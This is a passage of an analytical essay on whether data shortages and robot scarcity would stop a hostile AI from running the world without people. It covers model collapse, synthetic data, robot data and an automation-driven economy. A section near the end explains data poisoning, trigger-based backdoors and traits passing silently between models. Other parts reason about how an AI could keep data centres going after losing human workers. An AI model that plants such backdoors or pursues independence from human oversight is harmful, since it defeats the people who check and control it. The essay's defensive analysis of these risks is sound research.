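Vermeer rejects the argument that society should shut AI development down to be on the safe side, saying that it makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits. But someone could value the benefits highly and still prefer a delay, since a delay would only postpone them and extinction would lose them for good. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely extinction is and how far a delay would reduce the danger, and Vermeer's team estimated neither. Their work supports the safeguards he recommends much better than it supports his case against stopping.

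Other RAND researchers have since studied what governments should do if people begin to lose control of AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster a strong safety culture and adopt "secure-by-design" principles, which means building protection into a system from the start. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer helped to write, describes a series of crisis exercises about a robot insurgency. The participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can withstand disruption, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance.

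## Whether scarce or poor training data holds AI back

RAND's team assumed a capable and hostile AI and asked what else it would need. Many critics doubt that anyone can build such a system from existing data. They argue that developers are running out of good human writing, that AI-written text degrades the models trained on it, and that hardly any data exist for teaching machines physical skills.

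Human text is finite, but the shortage has not stopped progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Training on AI-written text ruins models mainly when developers discard the original data, which they have no reason to do. The lack of physical data is a much more serious obstacle. It also matters more to the doomsday dispute, because an AI could not do without people unless it had machines that could do their work.

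### How much human text is left

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Larger models need more tokens to make good use of their size. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) forecasts when the supply of tokens will run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch, wrote the paper and later revised it with figures up to 2024.

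The searchable web holds an estimated 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be four times higher or lower. Much of it is junk, and developers can probably use only 10% to 40% without making their models worse. But models can train on the same text several times, which stretches the supply by a factor of up to five. After both adjustments, the supply is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

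Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, the number of years $t$ until one model used everything would satisfy

$$15 \times 2.4^{t} = 400, \qquad t \approx 3.75$$

which points to about 2028. The researchers' fuller model, which allows for limits on computing power, gives the same median year and a range from 2026 to 2032. Heavy "overtraining", in which a developer feeds a model more text than its size calls for so that it is cheaper to run, would bring the date forward by about a year.

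Finding more text of the same kind would do little to delay a shortage. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the whole supply of text adds less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. They also calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

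The critics are right that this source is running down, and the period in which it was forecast to run out has begun. It is hard for outsiders to judge how close developers are to using it up, because the companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not publish the size of their training sets. But the forecasters thought developers would probably get around the shortage and keep improving AI by using AI-generated data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at 10%.

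Brookings was more pessimistic about the industry's prospects in July 2025. It argued that adding more data and computing power in training had "hit a wall", and that the remaining gains were small and limited to science, mathematics, logic and programming.

### When models learn from other models

AI systems can produce any amount of text. According to a report cited by Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day by 2024. A year of output at that rate would contain three times as many words as Llama 3's training set. The question is whether a model can learn anything worthwhile from such text.

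The best-known reason for doubt is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define it as a loss of accuracy and variety over several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on.

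A bell curve shows the later stage of the process, when variety shrinks everywhere.

1. Start with a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. Draw ten numbers from it.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of the ten numbers, and draw a new bell curve with those values. The new curve is the first "model".
3. Draw ten numbers from the new curve, throw the old ones away, and fit another curve.
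4. Keep going.

Ten numbers almost never have exactly the spread of the curve they came from. The estimates are right on average, so at first sight the errors ought to cancel out. They don't, because each error multiplies the last. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. With ten numbers per generation, the typical variance shrinks by about 11% each time, and after 20 generations it is

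$$0.89^{20} \approx 0.10$$

or a tenth of the original. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with any fixed sample size the variance eventually reaches zero. "Eventually" can be a long time, though. With a hundred numbers per generation, the same loss takes about 230 generations.

The team then tried it with language, using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which they trained further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 for each block, and trained the next generation on the result, repeating this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept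 a random tenth of the originals, the increase was minor.

In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled remarks about Revival architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

### Keeping the real data

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models. This is still a harsh assumption, because no new human data is added.

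They compared the two arrangements in a simple case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise, $d$ the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and $T$ the number of data points in each batch. If the data accumulate instead, the error is

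$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fractions arise because the earlier data dilutes each new batch. By the tenth generation, the newest batch is only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. After ten generations, replacing the data multiplies the first generation's error by 10, while accumulating it multiplies the error by about 1.55. With accumulation, that multiple never exceeds about 1.64.

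Experiments with more realistic models mostly gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of up to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose when AI-written stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved similarly. With pictures of faces, however, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses gradually vanished. The models were also tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the language experiment. The use of AI-written stories arguably helps the case, because that first round of AI-written text had done no visible harm.

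*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data may end up worse than one trained purely on real data, even if its error stays bounded. The result rules out endless decline, but it gives developers no reason to think that AI-written text is as good as human-written text.

### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser's team interpreted the same graph as showing that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped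 growing.

Some recent work is still pessimistic about synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and recovery as nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is synthetic. However, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a case in which a model learns only from another model's output and does not collapse, because the other model has a stable source of data. In this account, collapse comes from unstable sources and can spread from one model to the next.

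Large experiments are a better guide than either kind of theorem, and the largest is fairly reassuring. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one-third AI-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that even a trace of AI-written text does serious harm. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar result, with synthetic text making training up to 7.7 times faster than open web data, though this is the developers' figure for their own method.

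The type of synthetic text mattered a lot. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters from scratch, and training on those alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text. A mixture that was two-thirds textbook text also did worse, and one that was one-third textbook text overtook web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens. A plausible explanation is that a rewritten page still contains what its human author knew, while an invented chapter contains only what the model had already learned. The study covers only one generation of models, so problems could still appear after several. A high share of synthetic text also hurt larger models more, which is a reason for some caution about the very largest.

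Dramatic collapse is therefore avoidable, so the jackrabbit example offers little reassurance to anyone worried about superintelligence. The loss of rare cases is a more realistic concern, and Schaeffer and colleagues also take it seriously. It would hamper a system most in situations that few people have written about, and seizing control of the world would involve many of those.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

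AI-written text becomes much more valuable when something outside the model sorts the good from the bad. Suppose a model solves a certain mathematical problem only once in a hundred attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

and on average there will be five. Without a check, those five are lost among 495 wrong answers, and training on the whole pile would mostly teach mistakes. With an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program, developers can keep the five and train on them. The model then solves the problem more often, and can move on to harder ones. No human has to write anything except the problem and the check, and sometimes a computer can supply those as well.

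Training on synthetic data had worked in narrow fields long before chatbots. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself in games whose rules determine the winner. AlphaGeometry learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Its method is to generate a large stock of questions, select a few, get answers from a strong and verified source, and retrain the original base model on everything collected so far.

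AI has improved greatly at mathematics without a matching increase in human text. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article in the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The first test had 50 problems and the second was a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can hardly explain a rise from two or three solved problems to 42.

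The scores show that scarce text did not prevent progress in mathematics, but not how much of that progress came from training on problems with checkable answers and how much from bigger models or more computing power. Brookings may well have been right that gains were concentrated in fields with clear answers, but it wrongly took this as a sign that progress was coming to an end, when AI could still improve far more within those fields.

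Elsewhere, checking is slow, expensive or impossible. One computer can run a one-second test 86,400 times in a day, but one laboratory bench would need about 1,660 years to run a week-long experiment that many times. Some questions can't be answered quickly however much anyone spends. For example, nobody can tell now whether a ten-year plan to win over a foreign government is a good one, and by the time anyone can, circumstances will have changed.

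Some developers use another AI to grade such work, but the grader may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. A flawed check can also train a model toward the wrong goal, as happened with the racing game that rewarded points instead of winning. Villalobos and colleagues left open whether synthetic data would be as useful in ordinary language as in mathematics. They also thought that models would probably have to learn from real-world observation and experiments at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world. Silver and Sutton expect the same, and the need is obvious in practical laboratory work in biology, for example.

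Programming is quick to check, and so is breaking into a computer, because the attacker either gets in or does not. Poor data will therefore do little to hold AI back where software can already do harm without a body, which weakens part of the critics' case. Poor data is a much better reason to doubt scenarios that depend on new organisms, new factories or long political schemes succeeding at the first attempt.

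### The 100,000-year gap in robotics

Robots need a kind of data that the web does not contain. To learn to fold a towel, a model needs video of the task and the exact commands sent to each motor. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot data collected by remote control held about one year's worth.

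The size of his figure is easy to confirm for text. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, at 0.8 words per token. Assume an adult reads 240 words a minute, day and night:

$$\frac{12 \times 10^{12}}{240 \times 60} \approx 833 \text{ million hours} \approx 95{,}000 \text{ years}$$

A faster reader, at 300 words a minute, would still need about 76,000 years.

A fleet of robots could share the work of collecting the same number of hours.

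| Robots | Recording 24 hours a day | Recording 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 years | 285,000 years |
| 1,000 | 95 years | 285 years |
| 100,000 | 11 months | 2.9 years |

The gap in robot training data could last for generations or close within a few years, depending on how many robots are at work. Goldberg writes that "at current data-collection rates" a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, but he does not expect those rates to continue, so the figure is not a forecast. If the largest dataset doubled every year from his starting point, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Tenfold annual growth would shorten that to five years.

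The value of robot data depends on its variety as well as the number of hours recorded. A hundred thousand robots that all pack the same box would learn very little, however long they ran. Goldberg notes that industry already runs thousands of robots around the clock, but it saves little of their data, and most of them repeat jobs such as welding that hardly vary. General-purpose robots would meet enough variety to produce good data, but they do not exist yet, and developers need that data to build them. Selling 100,000 clumsy early robots to collect it would be difficult, because few customers will buy a robot just to improve the next model.

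Robots may also need far fewer hours than this. The comparison assumes that a robot must learn from about as much experience as a language model, but a child learns to use a spoon from far less. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, say that shared open datasets and methods that carry knowledge over from other kinds of data are partly easing the shortage. A robot foundation model, which turns images and instructions into movements, can start with what it has learned from pictures and text. If it can already recognise a cup, it only has to learn how to pick one up.

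Specialists are divided. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, think an approach like the one behind chatbots will produce humanoid robots capable of surgery or factory work within a few years. The Robot Report also says that researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have described a heated debate over whether progress should come from more data or more traditional engineering. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg was still making his case, saying that good data on handling objects were especially scarce.

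### Simulation, video and robots that earn their keep

Simulation is one way around a shortage of training data, since a simulated robot costs almost nothing and can practise much faster than a real one. It works well for drones and for robots that walk or do backflips, but Goldberg says it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Tiny changes in where a finger touches a surface, how far the material bends and how much friction there is can affect the result, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot may therefore perform perfectly in the simulator and fail in a real kitchen. Researchers call this mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap, and Perlo and colleagues warn that it can also cause accidents.

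A much more capable AI might write much better simulators, because this is the kind of programming task at which AI is improving fastest. But a simulator needs the right numbers for friction and bending. A person or robot has to measure these first, and Goldberg stresses that they are extremely hard to measure.

Human video is plentiful by comparison. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry. Even if every minute were useful, that would cover only about a third of the gap, and most of it isn't useful. The harder problem is recovering exact three-dimensional movements from flat video. Programs can track a hand approximately, but Goldberg does not expect them to become precise enough in the foreseeable future.

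Goldberg's own remedy is to put robots to work on limited jobs and save the data they record. Waymo does this with its driverless taxis, and Ambi Robotics does it with parcel-sorting machines, which gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million parcels. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering that makes the machines reliable enough to sell, and both have people on hand to help when a machine gets stuck. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. The data is also narrow. It covers about one parcel every seven seconds, so a robot could learn a lot from it about sorting parcels but little about repairing a power station.

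The data gap is good evidence that robots will not replace human maintainers soon, but weaker evidence about what would happen once a robot could do the work. Each human electrician has to train from the beginning, whereas a developer can copy the software from one trained robot to every machine of the same design. The gap therefore protects people only until robots learn the skills. Nobody maintains it as a safeguard, and several of the world's richest companies have good commercial reasons to close it.

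### Poisoned data and hidden traits

Bad data can produce a competent model that does harm, as well as the incompetent, less dangerous one the critics expect. In data poisoning, an attacker slips malicious examples into a model's training data. Xie and Hu describe a version called a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose. In one experiment, researchers used a backdoor to make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Models trained on public data of uncertain origin, including any trained on the open web, are particularly exposed.

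People have long planted misleading material online. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to the content farms that filled search results with worthless articles until Google pushed them down its rankings and DuckDuckGo removed them. Language models let an attacker do this automatically and on a far larger scale.

Harmful traits can also pass between models without an attacker. Xie and Hu review experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They then trained another copy of the original model on those data, and it came to prefer owls too, even when they filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

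A fondness for owls is harmless, but Xie and Hu worry that a malicious trait could spread in the same way. The two models must share a base, which may well be the case when a company uses one of its models to write training data for a similar one. This matters for misalignment because the usual precaution of reading through the data and removing whatever looks bad failed in the experiment. Generating the data with a model built from a different base would be safer.

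Developers have three main safeguards against bad data, and each has a known weakness:

- **Provenance** means keeping a record of where each piece of data came from. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track AI-written text across the whole web, and suggest that AI companies share the information among themselves. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-made, would help only with text from developers who agree to use them.
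- **Filtering** removes duplicates, junk and suspicious material before training. It improves quality, but it cannot catch a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.
- **Testing** looks for damage after training. Xie and Hu list some signs of collapse that are simple to monitor, such as falling variety and worsening performance on rare cases, and a developer who sees them can go back to an earlier model. A backdoor is much harder to find, because a tester has to stumble on the trigger.

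Provenance is the most useful of these against a backdoor, despite its gaps. If a developer learns that a source was compromised, they can use good records to remove everything from that source and retrain the model without identifying the trigger.

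## Robots, and whether AI could run without people

Even an AI trained on perfect data would run on machines that people build, power and repair, which is why RAND's team counted survival without human support among its requirements for extinction. How long this reliance protects people depends on robots. In late 2026, millions of robots work in factories, mostly repeating movements that engineers set in advance. General-purpose robots, which might eventually replace workers such as electricians, are mostly used to dance, greet visitors or collect training data. But there is a serious argument that an AI able to do all human mental work could increase the number of robots very fast, and the clumsiness of today's robots is rather weak evidence against it.

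### What a data centre needs from people

A data centre is a building full of computers, and some of its needs are much more urgent than others. Crews at power stations and in grid control rooms keep electricity supply and demand in balance. If they fail, batteries and diesel generators have to take over within seconds, and the fuel typically runs out within days. If the cooling pumps or fans stop, the chips shut down within minutes. Over weeks, technicians replace dead drives, power supplies and leaking pipes. Over years, the operator needs new chips, which come from a handful of factories that need very pure chemicals, specialised machines and engineers to maintain them. This supply chain also depends on miners, builders and lorry drivers, and on the people who make spare parts for the lorries.

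Chips are the hardest of these things to make, but an AI could go without new ones for the longest. If a tenth of the working computers in a data centre broke down each year and nobody repaired them, half would still work after about six and a half years ($0.9^{6.5} \approx 0.5$). In that case, an AI that lost its human workers would at first need only robots that could keep the power and cooling going, and would have several years to work out how to run the rest of the economy. Solar panels and batteries would make this easier because they don't need fuel deliveries.

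Listing every trade in the supply chain therefore exaggerates how much an AI would have to replace at once. But even the short list is mostly irregular repairs in awkward places, the kind of work robots do worst.

### Millions of robot arms, thousands of humanoids

According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and the number in operation reached a record 5 million. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, many of them for moving goods. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China has about 2 million of the industrial robots and accounted for 54% of new ones in 2024.

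Most industrial robots are programmable arms. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that these arms have been stronger and more precise than humans for over half a century. But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. Binder expects AI to remove that limit.

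Humanoids matter to the dispute because power stations and factories have stairs, ladders and tools designed for human bodies. Companies shipped just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC puts the worldwide total at about 25,000 and says the average price has fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*.

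Few of these humanoids went to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, found that more than 60% still went to entertainment, data production and research. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives the firm's other shares as 19% for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, compared with roughly 300,000 industrial robots installed in a typical half-year.

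By contrast, Smart Analytics Global told Bloomberg that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint probably define commercial use differently, since renting out robots for performances could also count as commercial. IDC's estimate (2026) is closer to Counterpoint's, with more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

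### From demonstrations to paid work

In April 2026 journalists visited a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people wearing headsets control humanoid robots doing jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. The centre records the robots' movements so that other robots can learn from them. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice perhaps one in 300, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Three employees said the centre depended on subsidies and had no clear path to profit. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

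Robots do much better when a company chooses one task and arranges the workplace around it. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the sewing-technology firm Aitu that separate pieces of fabric, a hard job because cloth slips and stretches. Aitu claims a 97% success rate for one product and one type of fabric. Its general manager says the robots cannot run a whole production process without people.

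A 97% success rate sounds high, but longer jobs multiply the chances of failure. If a repair takes 20 steps and each works 97% of the time, the robot completes it on

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

of attempts. With 100 steps, the figure drops to about 5%. Recovering from mistakes helps enormously. A robot that notices each failure and gets one more try succeeds at a step 99.91% of the time, and completes 100 steps on about 91% of attempts. This only works if the first failure does no damage. A robot can pick up a dropped cloth again, but a second try does not help once it has snapped a bolt inside a turbine.

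Short trials also show little about how long a robot can work alone. Xinhua reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. A robot that averaged one mistake every 760 tasks, or about every two hours and 40 minutes, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing such a shift without a mistake. A year without errors would be a more useful result for judging whether a machine could keep a power station running with nobody around.

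Humanoids are often slow as well. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, a large Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and that a person has to change the robot's hands for different tasks. The company is aiming for 80% of human productivity by 2027. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots from the American firm Figure AI move parts onto trolleys, and a BMW manager said they were "still slower than humans", according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*. But the G2 can be faster than a person at a single operation. It tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker.

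Robots are beginning to show less scripted behaviour. Perlo and colleagues mention robots that unpacked groceries with little prior information about the setting, and Binder says current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These demonstrations show what a robot can do, but a buyer also needs to know how often it succeeds.

Driverless cars are the best evidence that machines can act in public without constant supervision. In a company update reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), Tesla says its robotaxis have driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised. That shows the cars can work, but it is too few miles to show that they avoid fatal crashes better than people do, because roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Driving is also easier than repair work in one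 important way, because a car only has to touch the road, while a mechanic has to push, twist and pull objects that may be stuck or broken. Driverless taxis still rely on people to clean and repair them.

### Tesla's missed dates

Elon Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots that year. A year later he told investors that the company had "several hundred units deployed, primarily for learning, not productive tasks", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. Supply-chain reports in September 2026 projected that Tesla would reach 1,000 robots a week by the end of that month, while the company's public guidance was still for limited sales to other businesses in late 2026.

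In October Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk now expects deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027 and says the factory will need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. Tesla did not disclose how many it had made. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that the quarterly report also gave no orders or sales revenue for the robot.

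Tesla's delay comes from problems with both the hardware and the AI. Its engineers still find the hand one of the hardest parts to design, because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear with a skin that doesn't heal. The custom gears are not reliable enough, and Musk says Tesla has to make sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. The AI is also unfinished, so Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Even 20,000 robots recording day and night would need almost five years to close the data gap that Goldberg described.

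Musk's record is a good reason to discount his dates, but forecasters have also guessed too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected humanoid sales in China to reach about 28,000 in 2026. If the Chinese industry alliance's count is right, Chinese makers passed that number worldwide by the end of June. IDC has raised its forecast for global shipments in 2030 by half, to 750,000.

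### How machines could double the economy in a year

Binder argues that an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot. Remote jobs already include animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to perform surgery. In both cases, the manipulators were good enough for the work when a person controlled them.

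Robot labour would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Real payback times are longer. Aitu estimates about 18 months for its fabric robots, though these replace only part of a worker's job and run software far less capable than the AI Binder imagines.

His main argument concerns what happens to the output. Today there is little point in building many more factories than there are workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, an economy could put nearly everything into more machines, including more robots. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

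$$g = s\,y - d$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth of the stock of machines, $y$ is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, $s$ is the share of output reinvested, and $d$ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. With invented values of $y = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$, reinvesting a fifth of output makes the stock grow 6% a year and double in 12 years. Reinvesting all of it makes the stock grow 70% a year and double in about 16 months, and neither case requires any new invention.

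Binder bases the calculation on American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. This detail matters because a steelworks needs particular amounts of ore, electricity and machine tools to expand. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical production about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months.

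The start would be slower because robots and the machine tools to make them would be scarce. Binder expects many people to work in factories during the first years of the boom, probably more than before. AI systems could plan the work and direct them until there were enough robots to take over. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

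### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Humanoid makers will probably have shipped their 100,000th robot some time in 2027, if they ship the 50,000 or more that Counterpoint expects for 2026, a forecast reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. A billion robots is 10,000 times as many, and the number of doublings required is

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$$

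A billion machines that matched human workers and ran nonstop would work as many hours as 4 billion people on a 40-hour week. How soon that could happen depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Years from 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation, at 2025's 9% a year | 8 years | 107 |
| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 22 |
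| Smart Analytics Global's forecast for humanoid shipments, 2026 to 2030 | 16 months | 17 |
| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting everything | 1 year | 13 |
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 6.6 |

Humanoid shipments grew nearly fourfold in the year to mid-2026, which already matches the bottom row. But they started from a few thousand, with heavy state support, and going from 5,000 to 20,000 is much easier than going from 50 million to 200 million. IFR forecasts that installations of ordinary industrial robots will grow only about 7% a year, to more than 700,000 in 2028.

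Steady doubling also makes it easy to underestimate how soon there could be a billion humanoids. After seven doublings there would be 12.8 million, fewer than three for every industrial robot working today, but more than half the doublings needed to reach a billion would already have happened. Governments that waited until humanoids were common would have little time to decide what to do about them.

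### Wear, materials, permits and buyers

Reliability is the most immediate obstacle. Binder's $30,000 robot would earn $21,600 in a month of nonstop work, so it would lose money if it wore out after a month, as Musk fears. Robots and chips are such a small part of Binder's automated economy that making them ten times as expensive would barely slow it. The economy could therefore keep growing with robots that last six months instead of five years, which would cost roughly ten times as much per year of work, but a one-month lifespan would be a much bigger problem.

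Binder also denies that hardware is the bottleneck, though Tesla's trouble with robot hands seems to suggest that it is. He thinks intelligence and patience can make up for crude grippers, and people who have lost a hand do farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook. A factory designed for robots could also fix tools directly to their arms. The Optimus delays are therefore stronger evidence against quickly replacing people in existing buildings than against running factories designed for robots. This difference matters because an AI that had just lost its human workforce would first have to keep the existing buildings running.

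Raw materials are a weaker objection than they seem. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth, and only oil would run short. Binder calculates that an economy without fossil fuels would still double about every two years. However, production can depend heavily on an input that makes up a small share of its costs. Shortages of cheap chips, for example, halted car plants in 2021. A new mine can easily take ten years to open, and robots that dig faster would not shorten the surveys and permitting that take up much of that time.

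Permits could slow the build-out everywhere. Binder replies that the profits would be enormous and that countries that refused would fall behind those that agreed. According to a summary of his interview with Forethought, a research group, annual doubling would hold even under heavy regulation. He may be right about the incentives, but an industrial build-out is hard to hide and needs chips from very few factories, so governments that wanted to slow it could inspect the construction and withhold the chips. Whether they would agree to do so is a political question that can't be answered from tables of industrial purchases.

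Demand is now the main limit on humanoid robots. An unsigned repost on Puresource News, a weak source, reports that analysts see less demand for humanoids than factories could already supply. This fits what Reuters found in China, where government money and manufacturing investment have outpaced the robots' abilities. A robot that could do a person's job for a few dollars an hour would not lack buyers, so weak demand reflects the quality of today's machines and would not hold back better ones.

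None of these objections refutes Binder's calculation, because it assumes an AI that doesn't exist. He says that current systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. But the calculation shows that if such an AI arrived, a shortage of robots would probably protect people for years, not generations.

### The last task in twenty

Binder considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. He reasons that the workers this frees could move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He thinks someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then too.

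This is a strong argument about growth, but it implies almost the opposite about extinction. If the task left to people is essential, such as repairing transformers, the economy can grow twentyfold while they do it but would halt without them. Rapid growth in robot numbers therefore wouldn't by itself show that AI could do without people. Better evidence would be the first power station or chip factory that runs for months, repairs included, with nobody inside.

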